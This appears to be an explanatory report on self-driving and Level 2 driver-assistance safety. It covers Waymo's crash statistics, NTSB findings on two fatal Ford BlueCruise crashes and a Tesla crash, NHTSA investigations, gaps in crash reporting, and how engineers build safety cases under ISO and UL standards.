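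Insurance claims answer part of this objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars. Claims for damage to other people's property were 88% lower and claims for injuries 92% lower. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 only, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than average, so modern equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. Claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, but they follow legal liability, so crashes that other people caused don't count against the fleet. The reductions therefore aren't directly comparable with those for all crashes.

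### How many miles it takes

Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long way before their absence means anything. If human drivers cause λ deaths per mile, a fleet with the same risk has a probability of e^(−λM) of driving M miles without a death. That probability falls to 5% when λM equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. With no deaths, then, a fleet needs

M = 3 / λ

miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The US rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which gives 250 million miles.

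However, the national rate is a poor match for Waymo because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed to show a lower rate than people on the same streets |
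|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles would therefore be enough to show a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers' if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the first 50 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A smaller advantage would take much longer to detect. If robotaxis had half the human rate of fatal crashes, a fleet would need about 900 million miles for an 80% chance of showing any reduction. Waymo would reach that total in roughly three more years at its early 2026 pace.

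Waymo's evidence on deaths comes partly from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulator and depend on how realistically it models the other road users.

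Waymo has driven enough miles in its cities combined to show that its cars have lower rates of injury and airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers. The same is probably true for serious injuries, because Waymo's benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to erase the difference. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's cars in Atlanta have had no serious crash, but the benchmark predicts only about two, and a fleet as risky as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same record.

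### Which crashes disappear

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash, which matters for the argument about reactions. Its vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

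In most front-to-rear crashes involving a robotaxi, another driver hits the robotaxi. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, though the interval just includes no difference. Across all operators, Jang found that driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as the struck one (interval 0.05 to 0.23) in rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Robotaxis that braked abruptly would be hit more often, which would make this ratio look better, but there is no sign in the IIHS figures that Waymo's cars are hit more often than ordinary ones.

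The two-car model describes a car hitting the one ahead, so this is good evidence that a machine with steady attention avoids that crash. It doesn't isolate reaction time, because the same software also chooses the speed and the gap. The overall reduction is probably too large to be explained by reactions alone. The IIHS estimate discussed in the section on models was that perfect perception and an end to incapacitated driving would remove about a third of crashes, and Waymo's rate is about two thirds lower. The two figures cover different roads and years, but the difference suggests that much of the benefit comes from driving choices such as keeping to the speed limit.

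*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances so that differences in road or weather wouldn't distort the result. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most of the matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely during turns.

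Those two figures have received more weight than the evidence justifies. The study has no mileage data, so it can't show how often either group crashes. A fleet that did twice as large a share of its driving at dusk as human drivers do would have about twice the share of its crashes then, even if it drove equally well. The sample also combines driverless vehicles with Level 2 cars, which a driver must supervise. A robotaxi might crash at dusk because its sensors work poorly in that light, while a Level 2 car might crash for that reason or because its driver couldn't see or wasn't looking, so the pooled figure of 5.25 doesn't describe either kind of vehicle. Jang included only driverless cars and found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across the other's path made up less than half as large a share of their crashes as of human drivers' crashes. That result concerns the mix of crashes,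 not their frequency, and it doesn't directly refute the turning result because the studies were designed differently.

### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Crash rates leave out some harms. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may lead to a death without hitting anything, and one that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and in July 2026 the head of NHTSA called on operators to stop their cars interfering with emergency crews. NHTSA is also working on behaviour requirements for driverless cars.

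The same report describes Waymo recalling thousands of vehicles and suspending its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Human drivers make that mistake too, but they make it individually, while cars running the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever the same conditions arise. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering about 550,000 miles a day, so an error that occurs once in a million miles would happen about every two days.

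The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, but cars running the same software can share errors. The intervals also apply only to the software versions that produced the data, and Waymo pools every release since its driverless service began. Years of good results are therefore weak evidence that last week's update has no new flaw, or that the cars are safe on a type of road they have only just begun to use. But a company can correct a shared error in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

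### Why supervised cars are different

Waymo's figures can't be used to judge the safety of a car that its owner must supervise. The two kinds of system operate in largely different places, since Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where drivers mostly use Level 2 systems. Waymo's cars also carry laser scanners alongside cameras and radar, and operate only in areas the company has chosen.

The larger difference is what happens when the software misses a hazard. In the model of a supervised machine, the risk from missed hazards was qf, where q is the share of hazards the software misses and f is the chance that the supervisor fails to step in. With nobody on board to step in, f is close to 1, so a company can run a driverless service safely only if q is very small. A Level 2 designer can accept a much larger q by assuming that the driver will catch the hazards the software misses, but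 the track and simulator tests show how unreliable that assumption is.

Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the Waymo cars they studied and say it may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo has not yet operated. Another driverless fleet would therefore need its own crash record.

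## Investigations of individual crashes

Fleet crash records rarely show what the sensors detected, when an alert sounded, where the driver was looking or whether anyone braked. Investigators who recover the car's stored data can put these events in order, sometimes to within a fifth of a second. The order matters because a driver who looks up too late needs a different remedy from one who looks at the obstacle and does nothing.

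The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode (the cars are described in the first section). Three devices in each car were designed to store data from the last moments before a crash. The airbag computer kept five seconds of speed, pedal and steering data. The driver monitoring system (DMS) kept five seconds of gaze data and one photograph of the driver, taken two seconds before impact. The BlueCruise computer kept two seconds of camera and radar detections. Ford also received some data wirelessly during the trips.

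### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The Honda overturned and its driver died. The road was dry, straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at that speed.

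The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The driver monitoring system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds his gaze went back and forth.

| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
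| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 548 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 394 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 351 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 175 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 131 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 22 feet |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, and the DMS classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It gave no alert because each look at the road reset its five-second timer. None of his three glances at the screen exceeded the two-second limit that NHTSA recommends for a single glance at an in-car device.

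Under the braking assumptions used earlier, the Ford needed about 208 feet to stop, so the driver had to start braking 1.9 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react had to recognise the Honda at least 3.4 seconds before impact. Only the first of the three looks at the road came early enough, and it lasted 0.4 seconds. The second began 1.6 seconds before impact, so such a driver would have had about a tenth of a second left after reacting.

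The available 0.4 seconds may not have been enough to see a stopped car. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watching very short clips of road scenes could spot obvious hazards in under half a second when half the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips did, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. Hazards are also rare for a driver on a nearly empty motorway at night. But an attentive driver could have watched for much longer, and the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and changed lanes quickly to avoid it.

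The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 g/dL, about four times the legal limit for driving in Texas. Investigators could not establish why he had stopped, but his drinking may explain it.

Euro NCAP's standard for driver monitoring is stricter than Ford's. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after shorter glances away that total ten seconds within half a minute, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. It is unclear whether such a system would have prevented this crash, because the gaze data do not cover the three seconds between the second alert and the start of the table. The ten-second warning could have come as early as six seconds before impact or not at all, depending on what the driver did in those three seconds and how long he had looked away before the alert.

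### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help, according to the state police. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered to avoid the crash.

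This time the BlueCruise computer stored data from the crash. Two seconds before impact it was tracking a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right, almost certainly the Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. Then for about a second it registered no vehicle. The stopped Elantra appeared 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet away, with a confidence score of 0, and AEB needs the top score of 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

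The driver monitoring system (DMS) wrongly recorded the driver's eyes as on the road for all five seconds, with high confidence. Its photograph shows her upright with both eyes open, her forearms apparently on the steering wheel and a dark rectangular object in her left hand.

Investigators recreated the driver's position in another Mach-E at a Ford site, with a man of similar height holding a phone at the top of the wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, upright or sideways, the driver monitoring system (DMS) classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, it correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The raised phone sits in line with the road, and the camera on the steering column cannot detect that something is blocking the driver's view. The evidence about the system is strong because investigators read each classification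 live from the DMS, on a display that Ford had connected to it. The evidence that the driver was reading her phone is weaker, because her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash and investigators never got access to the phone itself.

She had also been drinking. A hospital measured her serum alcohol at 0.126 g/dL about three and a half hours after the crash. The NTSB converted this to a whole-blood level, added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, and estimated 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A second test found THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody had recorded when that sample was taken. A frequent user can have the same level long after the effects wear off, so cannabis may or may not have added to her impairment.

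Speed probably mattered as much as attention. The road's shape allowed drivers to see at least 524 feet ahead, a distance covered in 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph, but the Genesis blocked the view for part of that time. If the Elantra came into view only 209 feet ahead, two seconds before impact, a sober, attentive driver at 71 mph who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would still have hit it at about 64 mph. At 45 mph, the same driver would have stopped with nearly 30 feet to spare. The Elantra probably came into view slightly farther away, since the Genesis had already left the lane by then. The computer kept only two seconds of data, so investigators could not tell how much farther.

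The NTSB concludes that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond. On these figures, that is clearly true for a driver obeying the speed limit but doubtful for one going 71 mph, unless they steered around the Elantra as the Genesis driver did.

### Settings that made the crashes worse or could have

Neither driver had switched off AEB, although a Mach-E driver can do so and still engage BlueCruise. AEB comes back on the next time the car starts. The option made no difference in these crashes, because the software never commanded braking. It is still a poor design choice, since it lets drivers turn off the function with the best safety record while using the one most likely to lead them to look away.

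Ford also sells a version of ACC that follows the posted speed limit, and drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph over. BlueCruise works without this feature, and the car does not record whether it is on. In Philadelphia, the investigators inferred that it was off, because 71 mph is more than 20 mph above the work zone's limit of 45. The inference depends on the camera having read the signs, because the car's map still had the old limit of 55, which would have permitted 75 mph. Even with the 45 mph limit, the highest setting would have allowed 65 mph, and hitting a stationary car at 65 mph is not much better than hitting it at 72.

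The work zone did not make the system more cautious either. It had narrow shoulders, lanes a foot narrower than standard and warning signs for more than a mile, but its lane widths and curves were within the limits for Ford's hands-free mode.

### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB gives the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display, which it attributes to overreliance on the automation. It lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's drinking. For Philadelphia, it gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. The contributing factors are her speed and Ford's failure to tie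 BlueCruise to its speed-limiting function.

The NTSB's (2026) news release makes the order of those causes easy to miss, because its headline is about automation overreliance and its text does not mention the Philadelphia driver's drinking. Overreliance is also the least certain part of the finding for that crash. Investigators never interviewed the driver and could not establish how much she had used BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance from an earlier alert and the way she held the phone, but drunk drivers also use phones in cars without such systems. The inference is better supported in the San Antonio crash, where the driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and knew how the system worked.

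The NTSB (2026) sent its six new recommendations out in letters dated 14 April.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems on combining them with AEB, speed limiting and driver monitoring, on keeping drivers engaged, on preventing misuse and on maximum speeds |
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the carmaker of crashes that it must report |
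| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record whether the system was available and engaged, its alerts and its faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that catches repeated short glances and phones held in the line of sight, and that alerts drivers in time to limit how long they look away |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new cars |
| Ford | Keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is on, and set speed tolerances that suit the system and the road |

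The recommendations on driver monitoring and speed are the most relevant to the two crashes. A system that recognised the phone might have alerted the Philadelphia driver, and a tight speed limit would have given her and the car more time. Requiring AEB to stay on would not have changed either crash. All the equipment recommendations apply to new cars, so they would not change the Mach-Es already on the road.

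The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but it can't compel anyone to act, and some of its earlier requests have not been carried out. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, it asked the Department and NHTSA to define the data that automated cars should record and to require new cars to record them. In 2026 it judged the responses unacceptable, closed those requests and replaced them. It also repeated a call for cars that detect a drunk driver. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA had only asked for comments and, according to its published schedule, would finish analyzing them in November 2026.

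### Katy, Texas: an overridden system

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). Three days later, Tesla's head of AI wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. As quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he added that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the crash. According to the police report, the driver was not drunk.

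The NTSB's preliminary findings, published in July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), mostly support Tesla's account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph where the limit was 30 mph. The street ended at a junction where he had to turn right, and the car went straight on.

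So the driver and the carmaker may both have been right about whether the system was on. Pedal data show where his foot was but not why, since a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would produce the same data as one who wanted to go faster. Notebookcheck reports that he faces a manslaughter charge and that investigators are still examining why the car accelerated. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from its early findings on another fatal Tesla crash in Texas, and the same caution applies here.

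In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the drivers failed to act when the automated system did nothing, but in Katy the driver's action took the car out of the system's control. Counting all three as crashes with Level 2 engaged would combine different problems.

### Open defect investigations

The NTSB determines the causes of crashes, while NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. A NHTSA defect investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency closes the case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA also investigates single crashes. From 2016 to June 2026, it opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes with suspected use of driver assistance, and about two dozen deaths were reported in those crashes (Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*).

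The Tesla investigation that is furthest along concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated its investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving over concerns that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it (Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*). The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, which can all obscure a camera's view.

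Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. In July 2026, NHTSA sent the company 24 requests, including for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. NHTSA also asked about 15 marketing claims and about a 2024 change that turned a red warning yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. The document's title suggests that radar had a safety benefit, but it isn't test evidence. It is also hard to judge how often the cameras fail from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, and the relevant comparison would be with human drivers in the same glare and fog.

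In the second Tesla case, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million cars on 9 October 2025, after reports of Full Self-Driving running red lights and entering lanes against the direction of traffic (新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026)). Here the system makes a wrong move rather than failing silently, and the driver has to notice the error when it is already under way.

Both Tesla cases appear to be open in early December 2026, but the evidence is thin. The evidence for the poor-visibility case is a 5 December article, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), which carries a notice that AI generated it from public information. The evidence for the traffic-violations case is the September article on the 2.88 million cars. Neither article describes a recall or a closure.

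NHTSA also opened an investigation into Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024, after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and moved it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The NTSB's report doesn't discuss that investigation, whose status in December 2026 is uncertain.

### Crashes that nobody reports

Since 2021 a federal order has required carmakers to tell NHTSA about serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A company can only report crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB had heard about that crash only because a state trooper asked whether it had any experience with BlueCruise.

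Ford's cars transmit data, but not whether an airbag has deployed, so the company can't use the data to identify crashes. The NTSB compared the reports that carmakers filed between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35 and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Yet more than half of new cars from nine other large carmakers had lane centring in the 2023 model year.

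Of Tesla's reports, 83% came from data sent by the cars. The share for all other carmakers combined was about a quarter, calculated from the NTSB's figures. Without those reports, Tesla has roughly 415 and the others have about 320. Data transmission therefore explains much of Tesla's higher total, but not all of it. The rest could come from heavier use, worse performance or customers who complain more.

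Investigators can lack the data they need to establish what happened in a crash. The Ford in San Antonio stored nothing from its BlueCruise computer, so nobody knows whether its sensors detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the power had failed, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. In Philadelphia, the forward camera's stored images were 120 by 160 pixels, too coarse to show whether the Elantra's rear lights were on. Investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was engaged without Ford, which decrypted the data with tools that police forces can't buy.

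No US rule requires a car to store or send this information. In 2024, NHTSA extended the standard crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds but added no data about automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding it. The European Union requires new cars to store the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB concludes that the federal crash data probably don't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes or their causes.

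The order also covers crashes like the one in Katy because the system was in use shortly before impact, even if it had nothing to do with the cause. Treating the reports as a list of automation failures would therefore include some crashes that automation did not cause and miss some that it did.

### Only bad outcomes are investigated

Investigators choose crashes that were fatal, involved new technology or happened to come to their attention. They don't investigate drives on which the car stopped in time. Their findings therefore can't show how common a failure is.

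The NTSB has found driver inattention or distraction in every Level 2 crash it has investigated. In Williston the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving, and in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The selection of cases alone would produce much of this pattern, because an attentive driver would usually have prevented a crash into a large, visible obstacle. The pattern therefore does not prove that inattention is what makes Level 2 dangerous.

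Measuring the risk of distraction requires comparing how often drivers are distracted in crashes with how often they are distracted in ordinary driving. Investigations provide the first figure, though only from a handful of unrepresentative cases, and the second has to come from recordings of ordinary driving. In the Volvo trial described earlier, the group that used the system most was distracted for about a third of its time. If that is typical and a third of crashes involved distraction, distraction would add no risk. If nine in ten crashes did, a distracted minute would be 18 times as dangerous as an attentive one.

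It is also uncertain what would have happened without the automation. The San Antonio driver might have looked at his screen less if he had been steering, as several of the recording studies suggest, or he might have drifted out of his lane. The Philadelphia driver would still have been drunk and might have crashed anyway.

Avoided crashes often go unrecorded. The NTSB's report includes the two drivers who swerved around the stopped cars only because a Ford came along behind them and crashed. If the Ford had stopped, it would not have appeared in the crash statistics, and the two near misses would have left at most a police report on the Genesis, whose driver hit the barriers. Ford's driver monitoring system already stores gaze data when automatic emergency braking engages, the driver brakes hard or the airbag computer detects a crash. If carmakers collected those records along with the mileage,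 researchers could compare drivers who avoided a crash, through their own action or the car's, with drivers who did not.

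## The safety case: how engineers argue that a system is safe enough

Crash investigations show how a system failed and fleet records show how often, but both are available only after people have bought the car. A carmaker has to decide earlier whether the system is safe enough, using track tests, simulator experiments, recordings and calculations that each answer part of the question. Engineers combine this evidence in a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the US safety standards body UL Standards & Engagement, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

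### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Engineers split this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. In the argument, they explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims, and why these together support the original one.

The argument matters because evidence rarely fits a claim exactly. If a car stops for a dummy vehicle in every run at 43 mph, the result supports a claim about real vehicles at 70 mph only if someone can explain why the sensors would still work despite those differences. Writing the explanation down lets other people challenge it. A missing sub-claim does more damage than a weak one, because nobody collects evidence about it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) treats "safe enough" as a conclusion that needs an argument,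 not just a number.

### A worked case for a stopped vehicle

Take the claim "this motorway assistant does not create unreasonable risk when it meets a stopped vehicle". The assistant is a hands-free Level 2 system with AEB that works at up to 80 mph. The claim needs at least these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car seldom meets a stopped vehicle in its lane | Fleet data, recordings of ordinary traffic | The event is rare, so estimates are rough |
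| The car brakes for most of those it meets | Track tests, logs from test cars | The main IIHS test ends at 43 mph |
| The driver deals with the rest | Staged failures, recordings of drivers' gaze | Failure rates in experiments run from zero to 100% |
| The remaining collisions are seldom severe | Crash records, injury models | Unbraked collisions at motorway speed usually are severe |
| The car seldom brakes for nothing | Long road tests, records of cars hit from behind | Track tests hardly measure it |
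| Faults seldom disable detection or braking | Tests that inject faults on purpose | Testers must think of the fault first |
| The company hears of failures after release | Data sent by cars, crash investigations | Ford learned of one fatal crash from an owners' forum |

Mathematical models supply the argument that connects the rows. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW built the case for its first Level 3 system. For a short-lived hazard they multiply four quantities:

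λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ_s is how often the situation occurs per hour, p_b is the chance that the car behaves wrongly in it, p_c is the chance that a collision follows, and p_i is the chance that the collision injures someone. In a Level 2 car, p_b is the miss rate q from the section on models, and p_c is f, the chance that the supervising driver fails to step in.

Engineers can also use the formula to work backwards from a tolerable injury rate to the performance required of the car and driver. Werling and colleagues use an invented human benchmark of 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of driving. Suppose the company allows stopped vehicles to account for a tenth of that, or 15 injuries. Suppose also that a car encounters a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 10,000 hours, and that three quarters of unbraked collisions at motorway speed cause a severe or fatal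 injury, which is close to the NTSB's figure. In a billion hours, the fleet then has 100,000 encounters, of which only 20 may end in a collision. If the car misses half of the stopped vehicles, the driver may fail to prevent a collision in only one of every 2,500 misses.

Showing this with 95% confidence would require surprising about 7,500 drivers without a failure. When Victor and colleagues surprised 76 drivers on their test track, 21 crashed. Their hazard was harder than most because the car ahead swerved away and revealed it late. The other inputs here are illustrative, but even if stopped vehicles were ten times rarer, the company would need to test 750 drivers without a failure.

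Relying on the driver is therefore the weakest step in the safety case. If supervising drivers failed 28% of the time, as they did in that experiment, the car could miss only one stopped vehicle in 1,400, and a car that reliable would hardly need a supervisor for this hazard.

### Which standard covers which part

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers malfunctions such as a failed radar or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that controllability means the ability to avoid harm through the driver's timely reactions, so the controllability classes assume an attentive driver.

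The ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development must be. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which the sum of the class numbers determines the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total is labelled "quality management" (QM), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

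Suppose a fault stops the assistant from braking for a stationary vehicle. If severity is rated highest (3), exposure is low (2) and the driver can hardly prevent the crash (3), the total is 8 and the function needs ASIL B. If the engineers instead judge that the driver can easily take over (1), that change alone lowers the total to 6, and the standard requires no special safety measures.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm made such a judgement about the risk that a hands-free Level 2 function switches on where it should not. They rated the risk QM because the driver remains responsible for controlling the car, but a driver who is responsible may not be able to do so. They also analysed the same function under ISO 21448 and found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and was only normally controllable, which the standard requires engineers to examine further.

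ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A typical case is AEB that does not brake for a dark, stationary car because the signal is below its confidence threshold. The standard also covers misuse that the maker can foresee. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) defines misuse as foreseeable if the maker could anticipate it from the best knowledge of the system's design and of drivers' behaviour. After the Volvo recordings, it is hard for a carmaker to argue that distraction is unforeseeable.

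| Standard | Subject | In the stopped-vehicle case | Applies to Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | The radar fails, or a bug blocks the braking request | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a function that works as designed, and foreseeable misuse | The software rejects a weak signal, or the driver reads a phone | Yes |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | A reviewer looks for missing sub-claims and weak arguments | No |
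| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and monitoring of automated driving | The company sets a risk limit, tests against it and watches the fleet | No |

UL Standards & Engagement wrote UL 4600 for products that need no human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case should address but does not prescribe a technology, and it describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083) covers only Levels 3 and 4. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it appeared in April 2025, and ISO marked it for revision that December.

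The two standards that cover the whole safety argument therefore leave out Level 2, where a human has to catch the system's mistakes. Carmakers can still write a full safety case for a Level 2 system, but these standards do not require one.

Werling and colleagues argue that existing standards do not give engineers a way to show that even a Level 3 system is safe. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to fix every error they find, but a perception system will always miss some pedestrians, however much they improve it. ISO 21448 allows for this and suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole car into targets for its parts, but gives little guidance on how to do so.

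### Unreasonable risk and positive risk balance

Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) collects industry definitions in which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. This fits how people think about safety but gives engineers nothing to measure. The 2024 paper also objects that one industry white paper gives developers too much say in what is acceptable.

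Positive risk balance is easier to measure. It requires that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers would. BMW's version compares the rates of light, severe and fatal injuries separately, and requires the system's rate to be lower than the human rate by a safety factor. It leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

A system can pass this test and still create a risk that most people would call unreasonable. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 serious crashes a year, ten of them with motorcyclists. Automated cars prevent 40 of the other 90 but cause 15 new crashes with motorcyclists whom the sensors miss. The total falls to 75, but motorcyclists face two and a half times the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that a credible target should account for how the risk is distributed, including whether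 vulnerable road users bear more of it.

Whether a system is safe enough also depends on which human driving it is compared with. Per mile, US interstates have about a third of the crash rate of other roads, so a motorway system that matched the human average on those other roads would crash about three times as often as the drivers it replaces. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and the EU's regulation 2022/1426 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU text ties that baseline to the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate.

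For the motorway assistant, the fair comparison is the same car with AEB on and the driver steering. Suppose that, over the same distance, cars without AEB have 100 rear-end crashes, cars with AEB and the driver steering have 50, and cars whose drivers rely on the assistant have 65. The assistant then has 35% fewer rear-end crashes than cars without AEB, but 30% more than the alternative already on sale.

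The two criteria work best together, with the numerical comparison as a minimum and the judgement about unreasonable risk as a check on who bears the harm. Some safety cases also apply the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A car whose driver monitoring can't detect a raised phone might have a positive risk balance, but under this principle the company would still have to fix the flaw if it could do so at reasonable cost.

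### The "competent and careful" driver

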